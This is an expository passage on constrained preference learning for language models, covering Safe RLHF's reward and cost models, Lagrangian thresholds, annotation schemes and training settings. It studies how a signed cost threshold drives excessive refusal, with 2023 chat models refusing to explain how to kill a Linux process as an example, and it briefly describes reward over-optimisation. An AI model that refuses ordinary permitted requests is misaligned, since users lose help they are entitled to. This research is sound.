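# Separate reward and cost models in constrained preference learning for language models

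## Reward, cost, threshold and multiplier

Constrained preference learning trains language models with two scores based on human judgments instead of one. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, a cost model scores how harmful it is, and training raises the reward while keeping the cost under a limit. The best-known method of this kind is Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built at Peking University.

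The two scores often favour different responses. A complete, well-organised answer to a request for help with a crime does more of what the user asked than a refusal does, but it is also more harmful. If annotators give only one overall judgment, each has to make that trade-off privately for every pair, and nobody can later say how much harm the trained model is allowed to do. With separate scores, someone has to set an explicit limit on harm. A few methods try to exclude every harmful response, while most limit only the average harm. Methods also differ in who or what sets the limit.

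### Learning a score from comparisons

Constrained methods extend ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gives each response a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then train a reward model on comparisons in which a person has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. Finally, the language model responds to another set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last step. RLHF is now one of several stages in post-training, the work developers do on a model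 after it has learned to predict text from the web.

A comparison records only which response won, whereas the reward model has to give each response a number. The bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response a function of the difference between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

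Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the score. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. This loss is large when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order. Developers can fit a cost model with the same formula and the same kind of data, replacing "better" with "more harmful".

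A Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, because only differences enter the formula and adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Such a shift does not change which response has the highest reward, but it can change whether a cost meets a limit such as "expected cost at most 0", which compares the score with a fixed number. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that the shift can even vary from prompt to prompt, since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where harm begins, and developers have to get a zero point from another source, such as safety labels (yes-or-no judgments of whether a single response is harmful). Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the trained model to be safer than the model it started from by a chosen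 margin, so that any shift cancels out.

The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent enough to fit on one scale. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason for game-theoretic alternatives. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three majorities. Judgments of harm could form such a cycle as easily as judgments of helpfulness, and a cost model would then average over the disagreement.

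### Staying close to the reference model

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and hard optimisation against it can produce text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert lists repeated passages, sudden changes of language and plausible mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

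KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], averaged over responses y drawn from π

The symbol π stands for the trained model, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability; reinforcement learning calls such a rule a policy. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. It becomes large when the trained model often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. Standard RLHF then solves

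maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is a positive number that the developers choose. A large β keeps the trained model near its starting point, and a small one lets training chase reward. Lambert reports that most implementations of RLHF still use this penalty as of 2026. It limits how much the model changes and is indifferent to whether the change is towards harm or away from it, so it cannot do the work of a safety limit.

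### A limit on expected cost

The idea of maximising one quantity while bounding another comes from the theory of Markov decision processes. In these processes, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and allows only policies that keep each expected total cost within its bound. The theory predates language models and was developed for other problems. Routledge, which publishes Eitan Altman's textbook on these processes, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput.

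For language models the machinery shrinks a good deal. In the usual set-up the prompt is the state and the complete response is a single action, after which the episode ends. The response does not lead to a next state, and there is no future to discount. The running total of costs becomes one number, c(x, y), for one response to one prompt, and the problem reads:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

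A positive cost means a harmful response, and the threshold τ is the highest expected cost allowed. The constraint averages cost over prompts as well as responses, so a model can satisfy it while responding harmfully to one narrow class of prompts, if its cost on the rest is low enough.

### The Lagrangian and the best policy

The standard method for a problem like this one replaces the limit with a price. The Lagrangian subtracts from the objective the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, multiplied by a number λ that may not be negative:

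L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · (E[c(x, y)] − τ)

The goal is then to find the policy that maximises L when λ is chosen to minimise L. If a policy's expected cost is above τ, increasing λ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the expected cost is below τ, L is smallest at λ = 0, which removes the cost term from L. The multiplier λ is the number of units of reward that offset one unit of cost.

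For a penalty weighted by the multiplier λ to replace the cost limit exactly, some policy must have an expected cost strictly below τ. Huang and colleagues, and Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the constrained and penalized problems then have the same solution. This holds because the objective is concave in the policy's probabilities and the expected cost is linear in them. At the right λ, either the limit does not bind and λ is zero, or the expected cost equals τ.

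Once λ has a value, the cost merges into the reward. What remains is ordinary RLHF with the score r − λc in place of r, and its best policy has a closed form:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. For a given prompt, π_λ maximises the average of r − λc minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, because rearranging the logarithms turns that quantity into −β · KL(π ‖ π_λ) + β · log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π_λ.

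The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with reward and shrinks with λ times cost. Relative to the reference model, the log-odds of one response over another change by the difference in reward minus λ times the difference in cost, all divided by β. Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the expected cost of π_λ never rises as λ rises. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A stricter threshold therefore requires a λ at least as high.

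The formula gives the optimal distribution over responses, which a trained neural network only approximates. Because an exponential is never zero, every response that the reference model could produce keeps some probability at any finite multiplier. Any real system of this type shares this property.

### Hard constraints, soft constraints and fixed penalties

The distinction used here between hard and soft constraints comes from inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which infers the constraints an expert obeys from the expert's behaviour. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions, which for a language model is one prompt with its response. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2024) calls a constraint hard when its threshold equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have. The average cost can then stay within the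 threshold only if every trajectory has that lowest cost. A constraint is soft when the threshold is above the lowest cost. Some trajectories may then have costs far above the threshold, as long as enough others have costs low enough to keep the average within it.

The definition needs adjusting for language models. Liu and colleagues assume costs that never fall below zero, and earlier work in their field commonly puts the lowest cost at exactly zero, so "lowest cost" and "no harm" mean the same thing. Cost models in language-model alignment often give signed scores, with harmless responses below zero and some of them far below. A threshold at the lowest possible cost would then permit only the lowest-cost response, most likely a flat refusal. The sensible translation is to require that every response the model can produce has cost at most 0. Formally, this means replacing c with max(c,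 0), whose lowest value is 0, and setting τ = 0. The best policy under this rule gives each permitted response a probability proportional to its reference-model probability times exp(r/β), and gives harmful responses zero probability.

No finite multiplier λ produces a policy with no harmful responses. Replacing the cost limit with a multiplier requires a policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit, but the limit here is zero and an average of max(c, 0) cannot be negative. The harmful responses therefore vanish only as λ grows without bound, which makes Lagrangian training with an ordinary multiplier a tool for soft constraints.

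A fixed penalty has no threshold. Developers choose a weight in advance, subtract the cost from the reward at that weight, and train. The formula for the best policy is the same as before, with the chosen weight in place of λ, which is why fixed penalties and constraints are easy to confuse. The usual algorithm for a constrained problem instead adjusts λ during training. After each step it adds to λ a small multiple of the cost minus the threshold, so λ rises when the cost is above the threshold and falls when it is below, but never below zero. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, observe that a fixed penalty is this algorithm with the step size for λ set to zero, so that λ keeps its starting value.

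Their paper argues that fixed penalties are the wrong default when a requirement is not negotiable. A weight sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of cost, but it doesn't set the total cost that results. To reach a particular level of cost, developers have to guess a weight, train the model, measure the result and try again with a new weight. In one of their experiments, which required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, finding an acceptable weight took seven complete training runs. A weight that works for one model may also fail for another, because its effect depends on the scales of the reward and cost scores. If a cost model's outputs are twice as large, the same weight produces twice the penalty. A threshold would need rescaling too, but it is in the same units as the cost it limits.

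They add that in some problems no fixed weight gives the right solution. One example is minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a level between 0 and 1. The solution is the interior point where sin(x) equals that level, but every fixed weight puts the minimum at an end of the interval. The objection is weaker for the problem above, which is concave when treated as a choice among all distributions over responses, so a correct weight exists. It is harder to say whether the objection applies when the choice is over a network's parameters instead of free probabilities. In either case, the weight is still hard to find.

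Ramirez and colleagues use "hard" more loosely than the ICRL survey does. In their view, a requirement is hard if it is not negotiable, and a fixed penalty makes it negotiable. Their hypothetical example is a language model that must produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness. A limit on average cost permits the same trade and is soft by the survey's definition. Its advantage over a fixed penalty is that it states a number, which outsiders can check and developers cannot relax without visibly changing the problem.

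### A worked example

An invented example shows how these pieces interact. Suppose a user asks for something risky, and the reference model gives equal probability to a refusal (reward 0, cost −4), a careful answer (reward 1, cost −1) and a harmful answer (reward 2, cost +5). With β = 1, the closed form gives the following figures.

| Rule | λ | Refusal | Careful answer | Harmful answer | Expected reward | Expected cost |
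|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no training | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward only, no constraint | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.58 | 2.72 |
| Soft constraint, τ = 0 | about 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Soft constraint, τ = −3 | about 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.32 | −3.00 |
| Hard constraint, every cost at most 0 | no finite value | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | −1.81 |

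Training on reward alone raises the share of harmful answers from a third to two thirds. A cost of 0 is the line between harmless and harmful answers, but a threshold of 0 limits only the average cost, and the model that satisfies it still gives the harmful answer 31 per cent of the time. Refusals offset the harmful answers in the average, with five refusals at −4 cancelling four harmful answers at +5. The reference model also has an expected cost of 0, so in this case the threshold requires only that training not raise the average.

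Lowering the threshold to τ = −3 nearly eliminates the harmful answer, but it also reduces the careful answer from 41 to 28 per cent and raises refusals to 70 per cent. This follows from the log-odds. The careful answer has a reward 1 lower than the harmful one and a cost 6 lower, so it becomes the more likely of the two once λ exceeds 1/6. The refusal has a reward 1 lower than the careful answer and a cost 3 lower, so it becomes more likely than the careful answer once λ exceeds 1/3. The λ required for τ = −3 is well above both values. Because the cost is signed, a careful answer at −1 counts as worse than a refusal at −4 although both are harmless, and a large λ magnifies that difference.

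The hard constraint removes the harmful answer and leaves the odds between the other two as reward alone would set them. Its expected reward is 0.73, compared with 0.32 for the soft constraint at τ = −3, which still permits a little harm. The soft constraint loses most of that reward because costs can be negative, not because the limit is soft. If negative costs count as zero, a soft limit of 0.1 on the average cost also reduces the harmful answer's probability to 2 per cent, and the expected reward is 0.76.

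Two models with the same average cost can behave differently. The hard-constrained model has an expected cost of −1.81. The best policy under a soft constraint with τ = −1.81 has the same expected cost, but it gives the harmful answer about 11 per cent of the time and refuses in nearly half of all cases.

Real models have also refused too often. Lambert recalls chat models of 2023 that declined to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer, apparently because of the word "kill". He attributes such failures to a combination of training methods, data guidelines and developers' instructions to the deployed models, and says they have since become less prominent. Those cases do not show that a low threshold was at fault, but in the example above, a low threshold on a signed cost is enough to cause excessive refusal in a model that has followed its training objective perfectly.

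## Safe RLHF: turning human labels into a cost model

In the worked example, every response had a known cost, but in practice developers have to train a cost model to assign one. Dai and colleagues trained the Safe RLHF cost model on two kinds of human judgment. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine which one gets the higher cost, and safety labels on single responses determine where on the cost scale harm begins.

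### Labelling first, ranking second

The annotation scheme comes from BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from a Peking University team that shares members with the Safe RLHF team. They took prompts that earlier researchers had written to provoke harmful replies and had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, answer them. More than 70 annotators then judged the answers in two stages.

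In the first stage, an annotator reads one prompt with one response and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm. The categories include violence, terrorism, child abuse, privacy violations, lying and cheating, and controversial political topics. The response counts as safe only if the annotator finds no risk in any category. Annotators judge the prompt and response together, so they can label the pair safe when the question is dangerous but the answer steers the user away from harm. A moderation tool that scores each utterance separately might reject the same question.

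In the second stage, the annotator sees several responses to one prompt, along with their safety labels, and ranks them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Helpfulness covers only quality, clarity and relevance, so an accurate step-by-step answer on making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness even though it counts as extremely harmful. The harmlessness ranking must place every response labeled safe above every response labeled unsafe. Annotators who disagree with a label can flag it and rank the responses as they see fit, and the research team then corrects the affected comparisons.

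Under this rule, the labels already determine how a safe response ranks against an unsafe one. Comparing two responses adds information about their order only when they have the same label, by showing which of two unsafe responses is worse or which of two safe ones is safer.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the two rankings with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B follows the instruction more completely and is better structured. They expect annotators to prefer B for helpfulness and A for harmlessness, and to label A safe and B harmful. In their data collection, each prompt received three to six responses, which gives 3 to 15 pairs. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings of these pairs, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

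### Evidence for separate labels

To test whether judging helpfulness and safety separately helps, Dai and colleagues had annotators give a single overall preference for each pair of responses from the first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on this combined question, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In the researchers' spot checks, approval of the annotators' work fell from at least 90% to below 80%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the gain of 5 to 7 points from separate judgments is considerable.

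Ji and colleagues report less encouraging figures for BeaverTails. Annotators agreed 62.39% of the time on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as on the combined question in the later project. The two projects used different data, so this doesn't refute the comparison above, but it suggests that asking separate questions doesn't guarantee high agreement. Annotators agreed far more often on the safety label, at 81.68%. Since they called about 55% of the responses unsafe, they would have agreed about 51% of the time by chance. People seem to find it easier to say whether a response is harmful than to say which of two responses is more harmful.

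The trained models also provide evidence. Dai and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF on the combined preferences made the model notably more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, repeated the comparison on a larger dataset with three starting models. They measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on harmlessness. Switching from combined to separate preferences raised this share from 88.6% to 94.0% for one model and from 86.8% to 92.5% for another, but only from 86.1% to 86.5% for the third. Helpfulness improved by 3 to 6 points for all three. Because these experiments used ordinary RLHF for the combined preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ones, they don't isolate the effect of the labels. The agreement rates are cleaner evidence about the labels themselves.

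### The cost-model loss

Both of Safe RLHF's scoring models start from LLaMA-7B, a language model whose last layer Dai and colleagues replaced with one that outputs a single number. The reward model uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss on the helpfulness comparisons. The cost model's loss has two further terms. Let y₁ be the response that the annotator ranked as more harmful and y₂ the other one, and let s be +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a safe label. The loss for one pair is

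−log σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · c(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · c(x, y₂))

The first term is the usual comparison loss, which depends only on the gap between the two costs. The other two terms compare the sign of each response's cost with its label. A response labeled harmful adds 0.05 to the loss if its cost is +3, but 3.05 if its cost is −3. The figures are reversed for a response labeled safe.

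The label terms look like an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, but they also fit the Bradley-Terry model. Imagine for each prompt a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful, and give it a cost of 0. A harmful label then amounts to a judgment that y is more harmful than y₀, which has probability

σ(c(x, y) − c(x, y₀)) = σ(c(x, y))

A safe label is treated as the opposite judgment, which has probability σ(−c(x, y)). Each label therefore adds a comparison with y₀, whose cost is fixed in advance. Nobody has to write y₀ or show it to an annotator, because the formula uses only its cost.

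In practice, the loss also includes a small penalty on the square of each cost, which keeps the scores from growing too large. The penalty's weight was zero in the first of the three training rounds and 0.01 afterwards. Without labels, this penalty would still determine a zero point, but that point would be in the middle of the scores, regardless of where harm begins.

Dai and colleagues report how often the models' predictions matched the annotators' labels on test data. They trained new reward and cost models in each round, and for evaluation they also trained one pair on data from all three rounds.

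| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking pairs | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking pairs | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The ranking accuracies are better than they look, because disagreement among annotators limits what any model can achieve. If annotators judge independently and agree 66.53% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences would match a single annotator's choice at most about 79% of the time. The last row, which matters more for a threshold, shows that from the second round on, the cost model put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero according to its label. The drop after the first round may reflect harder data, since the researchers then began adding prompts from their own attacks on the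 model.

Both parts of the loss mattered. When Dai and colleagues used the raw output of a safe-or-harmful classifier as the cost, training improved harmlessness far less. Without the label terms, they had no basis for adjusting the multiplier, so the method reduced to a fixed penalty.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Comparisons determine costs only up to an added constant. This creates an identification problem, in which several different cost functions fit the data equally well. Suppose a model refuses a request 50% of the time, gives a careful answer 30% of the time and gives a harmful answer 20% of the time. The table shows two invented cost functions, where the second adds 2 to every cost in the first.

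| | Probability | Label | First cost function | Second cost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | safe | −3 | −1 |
| Careful answer | 0.3 | safe | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful answer | 0.2 | harmful | +4 | +6 |
| Expected cost | | | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Meets τ = 0? | | | yes | no |
| Loss from the three comparisons | | | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Loss from the three labels | | | 0.38 | 1.63 |

The two functions rank the responses identically and predict every comparison with the same probability, yet the same model passes under the first and fails under the second. The labels distinguish the functions because the second gives a positive cost to the careful answer, which is labeled safe, and its loss on the labels is more than four times as high.

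An unknown constant in the costs is equivalent to an unknown threshold. If every cost rises by k, requiring an expected cost of at most 0 is the same as requiring at most −k on the original scale. The second function with τ = 0 therefore sets the same limit as the first with τ = −2. For any fixed multiplier λ, the constant does not change the best policy, because it cancels when the probabilities for each prompt are scaled to add up to 1. It affects training only by changing how large λ has to be. If the constant varies between prompts, its average over the prompts shifts the threshold, so a new mix of prompts can tighten or loosen the limit even if τ and the cost model stay the same.

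The labels anchor zero cost near an even split among annotators, which isn't quite the point where harm is absent. Taken alone, the label terms are smallest when σ(c) equals the share of annotators who would call the response harmful. If 70% of them would, the best-fitting cost is about 0.85, and if they split evenly it is 0. Nearly half of annotators may therefore consider a response harmful even if its cost is just below zero. The comparison terms pull the scores somewhat away from these values, since a single scale has to fit both kinds of judgment.

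### Later methods without the label terms

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a statistical safety test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, omits the label terms and trains the cost model on comparisons alone. They describe the label terms as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones. The terms do push the two groups apart, but they also make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful responses, which this description leaves out.

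HC-RLHF treats a cost above 0 as harmful and uses τ = 0 in its main test, although nothing in its comparison loss supports that reading. The thresholds in its experiments, which run from 0 down to −12, apply to one cost model's scale, and a threshold of −4 on another model could be stricter or looser. The comparison with Safe RLHF is still fair in one respect, because Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model for both methods. Developers could correct the scale after training by scoring a modest number of labelled responses and subtracting the cost that separates safe responses from harmful ones, but this would require safety labels, which the comparison loss does not use.

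Primal-dual DPO uses the labels at a different point. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first training a reward model. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) learn about harm from comparisons only, but the version of their algorithm with theoretical guarantees also collects safety labels whenever it updates λ. Annotators judge several times whether each response sampled from the current model is safe. If a share z of the answers is "unsafe", the estimated cost is log(z / (1 − z)), so three "unsafe" answers out of ten give −0.85 and an even split gives 0. The average of these estimates shows whether the model is above or below the limit, so τ = 0 keeps a definite meaning.

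Du and colleagues did not use this procedure in their experiments, because collecting fresh human judgments during training is expensive. In one version they fixed λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the method applied a fixed penalty and the threshold had no effect. In the other they updated λ with a cost model that the Safe RLHF project had released, so the zero point was the one that the project's annotators had set for a different training method.

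### Who sets the zero point

In Safe RLHF, several groups helped draw the line between safe and harmful. The researchers adopted the 14 harm categories from BeaverTails. After early consultations showed that annotators could struggle to separate helpfulness from harmlessness, they wrote two guides for the annotators, one on the categories and one on ranking. A commercial data-annotation firm then recruited and managed the workers. From roughly 200 candidates, the project kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key.

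Dai and colleagues also checked at least a tenth of every batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% or more of what they checked. They did not aim for complete agreement, partly because of the expense and partly because it might have brought more of their own biases into the data. The annotators decided individual cases, but the answer key and the checks kept their collective judgment close to the researchers'. The paper describes no role for users or any outside body in this process.

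The labels depend on the list of categories as much as on the people who apply it. A response counts as safe only if it is free of risk in every category, so adding a category can only turn safe responses into harmful ones. The 14 categories include controversial topics and politics, so a remark on a divisive issue can receive the same label, +1, as instructions for a terrorist attack. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, and these two would almost never share one, so the comparisons rarely separate them. The cost model may still learn to score the attack instructions higher, but no term in the loss requires it to. This is a serious gap when the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts.

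### Severity levels

PKU-SafeRLHF, the 2024 successor to BeaverTails, collected the kind of information that could fill the gap. The dataset covers 265,000 prompt-response pairs, which people and AI systems labelled jointly. For each unsafe pair it records one of three levels of severity:

- Minor harm has short-term effects on individuals, who can recover without outside help.
- Moderate harm usually breaks the law. It may hurt individuals severely or a group to a limited extent, and it calls for government or professional intervention.
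- Severe harm affects groups widely and for a long time, and recovery takes national or international resources.

These levels apply to single responses, so a cost model could use them to give severe harm a higher cost than minor harm, even across different prompts. But the cost loss that Ji and colleagues publish uses only the labels +1 and −1. They use the severity levels to train a separate moderation model that sorts harmful responses by severity. That model distinguishes safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy.

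The same project also compared its cost model's scores with human safety grades. Annotators graded responses on a scale where 3 or lower means unsafe, and a cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4. This supports reading the sign of the cost as a safety judgment, at least on average and by the standards of this project's annotators.

Those standards had changed since BeaverTails. The new list has 19 categories, including copyright, threats to national security and disruption of public order, but no longer has a separate category for political controversy. A response could therefore be harmful under one list and safe under the other, and cost models trained on the two datasets could classify it differently even if both fitted their labels perfectly. Setting the threshold to zero on both models would therefore impose different limits.

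### Preferences that arrive mixed

All of these projects could collect separate safety and helpfulness labels from annotators. Lin and Brown (2026) argue in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that collecting them separately is often unrealistic. Safe RLHF needs a separate type of label for each objective, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning typically assumes that the reward is known. In their view, real preferences reflect an unknown mixture of aims, without labels showing which choices were about safety.

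Lin and Brown assume instead that users have different goals but share a dislike of unsafe actions. Each user's reward is then a personal part plus a common part, which subtracts a large penalty K for every unsafe step. If K is greater than any difference personal goals could make to the reward over a whole trajectory, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. They prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited preference data from such users scores all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones. Some cut-off therefore separates the two groups, but its location cannot be determined from the preferences alone, which is the same identification problem as before.

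A single reward model also learns the users' personal goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model's ranking becomes identical to that group's. In one simulated running task, users who wanted a low speed supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the learned reward overrated slow runs. Adding such a reward to a new task that calls for speed would encourage the agent to run slowly.

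Lin and Brown avoid adding the rewards together by first inferring which kind of user produced each set of preferences, then learning a separate behaviour, or skill, for each kind. On a new task, a controller maximises only the task's reward but can act only by choosing among the learned skills. Since all users avoided unsafe actions, the skills should avoid them too.

They tested two versions on six simulated control tasks with artificial users. On average, the versions cut safety violations to 2 or 3% of the level produced by training on the task reward alone, and they reached 92 to 93% of the task performance of a method with access to the true safety signal. An equally weighted blend of the task reward and a single learned reward left 5% of the violations and reached 82% of that performance. A baseline modelled on Safe RLHF, which learned from comparisons about safety alone, did best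 among the methods without the true signal, with 1% of the violations and 104% of the performance. The experiments thus support using separate labels wherever developers can get them, and the objection is strongest where separate labels are unavailable.

The evidence for language models is limited so far. Lin and Brown ran one simplified test with a single query and three categories of response, each containing safe and harmful examples. Their method never chose a harmful response, but it scored 0.75 on the task, compared with 0.95 for training on the task reward alone.

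The assumption that people share a view of safety is also open to doubt. In BeaverTails, nearly one in five pairs of safety judgments conflicted, even though the annotators worked from the same written categories. When Lin and Brown flipped some of their artificial users' preferences at random, task performance held up but safety got worse. Their method also has no cost threshold for developers to set or publish.

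## Safe RLHF: from a rule for every response to a limit on the average

Once a cost model has a zero point between safe and harmful responses, developers can write a hard constraint. Dai and colleagues start with one but replace it with a soft constraint before any training.

### The hard constraint and its replacement

The first version of their problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)], subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y from the model

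Dai and colleagues call this their primary goal but add that guaranteeing safety for all potential responses "is not straightforward using RL methods". They don't explain the difficulty, which arises because reinforcement learning works from a sample of responses, while a language model gives some probability to almost any string of words, so no sample can show that all the responses outside it are harmless.

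They therefore put the expected cost in place of the individual cost and add an adjustable constant d:

maximise E[r(x, y)], subject to E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Moving d to the other side gives E[c(x, y)] ≤ −d, so the threshold τ is −d. If d = 3, then τ = −3. The value of d directly controls the average cost, although Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to control the probability of harmful responses. Very safe responses can offset harmful ones in that average, as in the earlier three-response example.

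Suppose that every harmful response has a cost of +5, every safe one has a cost of −4, and the limit on the average is τ = −3. At most 11% of responses can then be harmful. If the model learns to refuse more emphatically, so that its safe responses have a cost of −6, the same limit allows 27%. The limit also doesn't separate severity from frequency, because one response at +20 adds as much to the average as four at +5. If the lowest possible cost is −10, τ = −3 allows up to 70% of responses to be slightly harmful, with costs just above 0, and τ = 0 allows nearly all of them to be. When harmful responses earn more reward than safe ones, training will increase their share up to what the limit allows.

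Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an observation from earlier work that safety usually saturates, meaning that once a system meets the requirement, more caution makes it no safer. A signed cost does not saturate, so extra caution on harmless responses keeps lowering the average cost.

### The training loop

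In each round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues collect prompts, have annotators judge the current model's responses, train a new reward model and a new cost model, and then train the language model using both. The last step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model's probabilities. The version with a Lagrange multiplier is called PPO-Lagrangian.

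The language model writes two responses to each prompt. The reward and cost models score only complete responses, but a penalty for drifting from the reference model applies at every token (a word or piece of a word), lowering the reward and raising the cost. Two networks called critics estimate the reward and cost to expect from each point in the response. The advantage is the difference between the actual reward or cost and the critic's estimate. When it is positive, the token led to a response that was more helpful than expected, in the case of reward, or more harmful, in the case of cost.

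Ignoring PPO's limits on step size, training makes a token more likely in proportion to

(A_r − λ · A_c) / (1 + λ)

where A_r and A_c are the two advantages. A single critic for r − λc would give the same quantity if its estimates were perfect, but it would go out of date whenever λ changed. Separate critics avoid this problem because neither one's target depends on λ.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the two weights add up to 1. At λ = 1 reward and cost count equally, and at λ = 5 cost has five sixths of the weight. This keeps the updates from growing with λ, but it also changes the problem being solved. The drift penalty is part of both scores, so its total weight after the division is β whatever λ is, while the weight on reward shrinks. The best policy becomes

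π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / (β · (1 + λ)))

β is larger than in the standard solution by a factor of 1 + λ. A stricter threshold therefore raises the penalty on harm and also holds the model closer to its starting point. The 2023 preprint by Dai and colleagues applies only half of β to each score, and gives the division as the reason. The version published in 2024 applies the full β to each, so its equations hold the model twice as tightly.

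Another term in the loss keeps training the model on the Alpaca instruction data so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. This term is not divided by 1 + λ.

After each step comes the multiplier. Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of the cost model's outputs, written c̄ here, and update

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (c̄ − τ)

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero without any further rule. It also makes the speed of the response depend heavily on where λ already is. With α = 0.04 and an average cost that stays 2 above the threshold, λ needs about 114 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only 13 to go from 1 to beyond 10. A long spell of safe behaviour can lower λ so far that it reacts slowly when harm returns, while a λ that is already high can run away.

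Both problems can also arise without the logarithm. Spoor and colleagues explain that the ordinary additive rule can make λ oscillate because it accumulates past violations, and that the model then repeatedly breaks the limit during training. The convergence theory they summarise requires the policy to settle much faster than λ changes. Dai and colleagues' published training curve for their first round covers about 300 steps, which leaves little time for the policy or λ to settle.

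### The thresholds: 0, −3 and −3

The three rounds produced the models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. The table lists the settings for each and the prompts that Dai and colleagues used both to collect labels and to train the model.

| | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold τ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 (27%) | 1,480 (30%) | 1,501 (27%) |
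| Safety prompts, solved | 379 (7%) | 1,449 (30%) | 2,471 (45%) |
| Safety prompts, unsolved | 3,491 (66%) | 1,500 (31%) | 942 (17%) |
| Red-team prompts | 0 (0%) | 464 (9%) | 636 (11%) |

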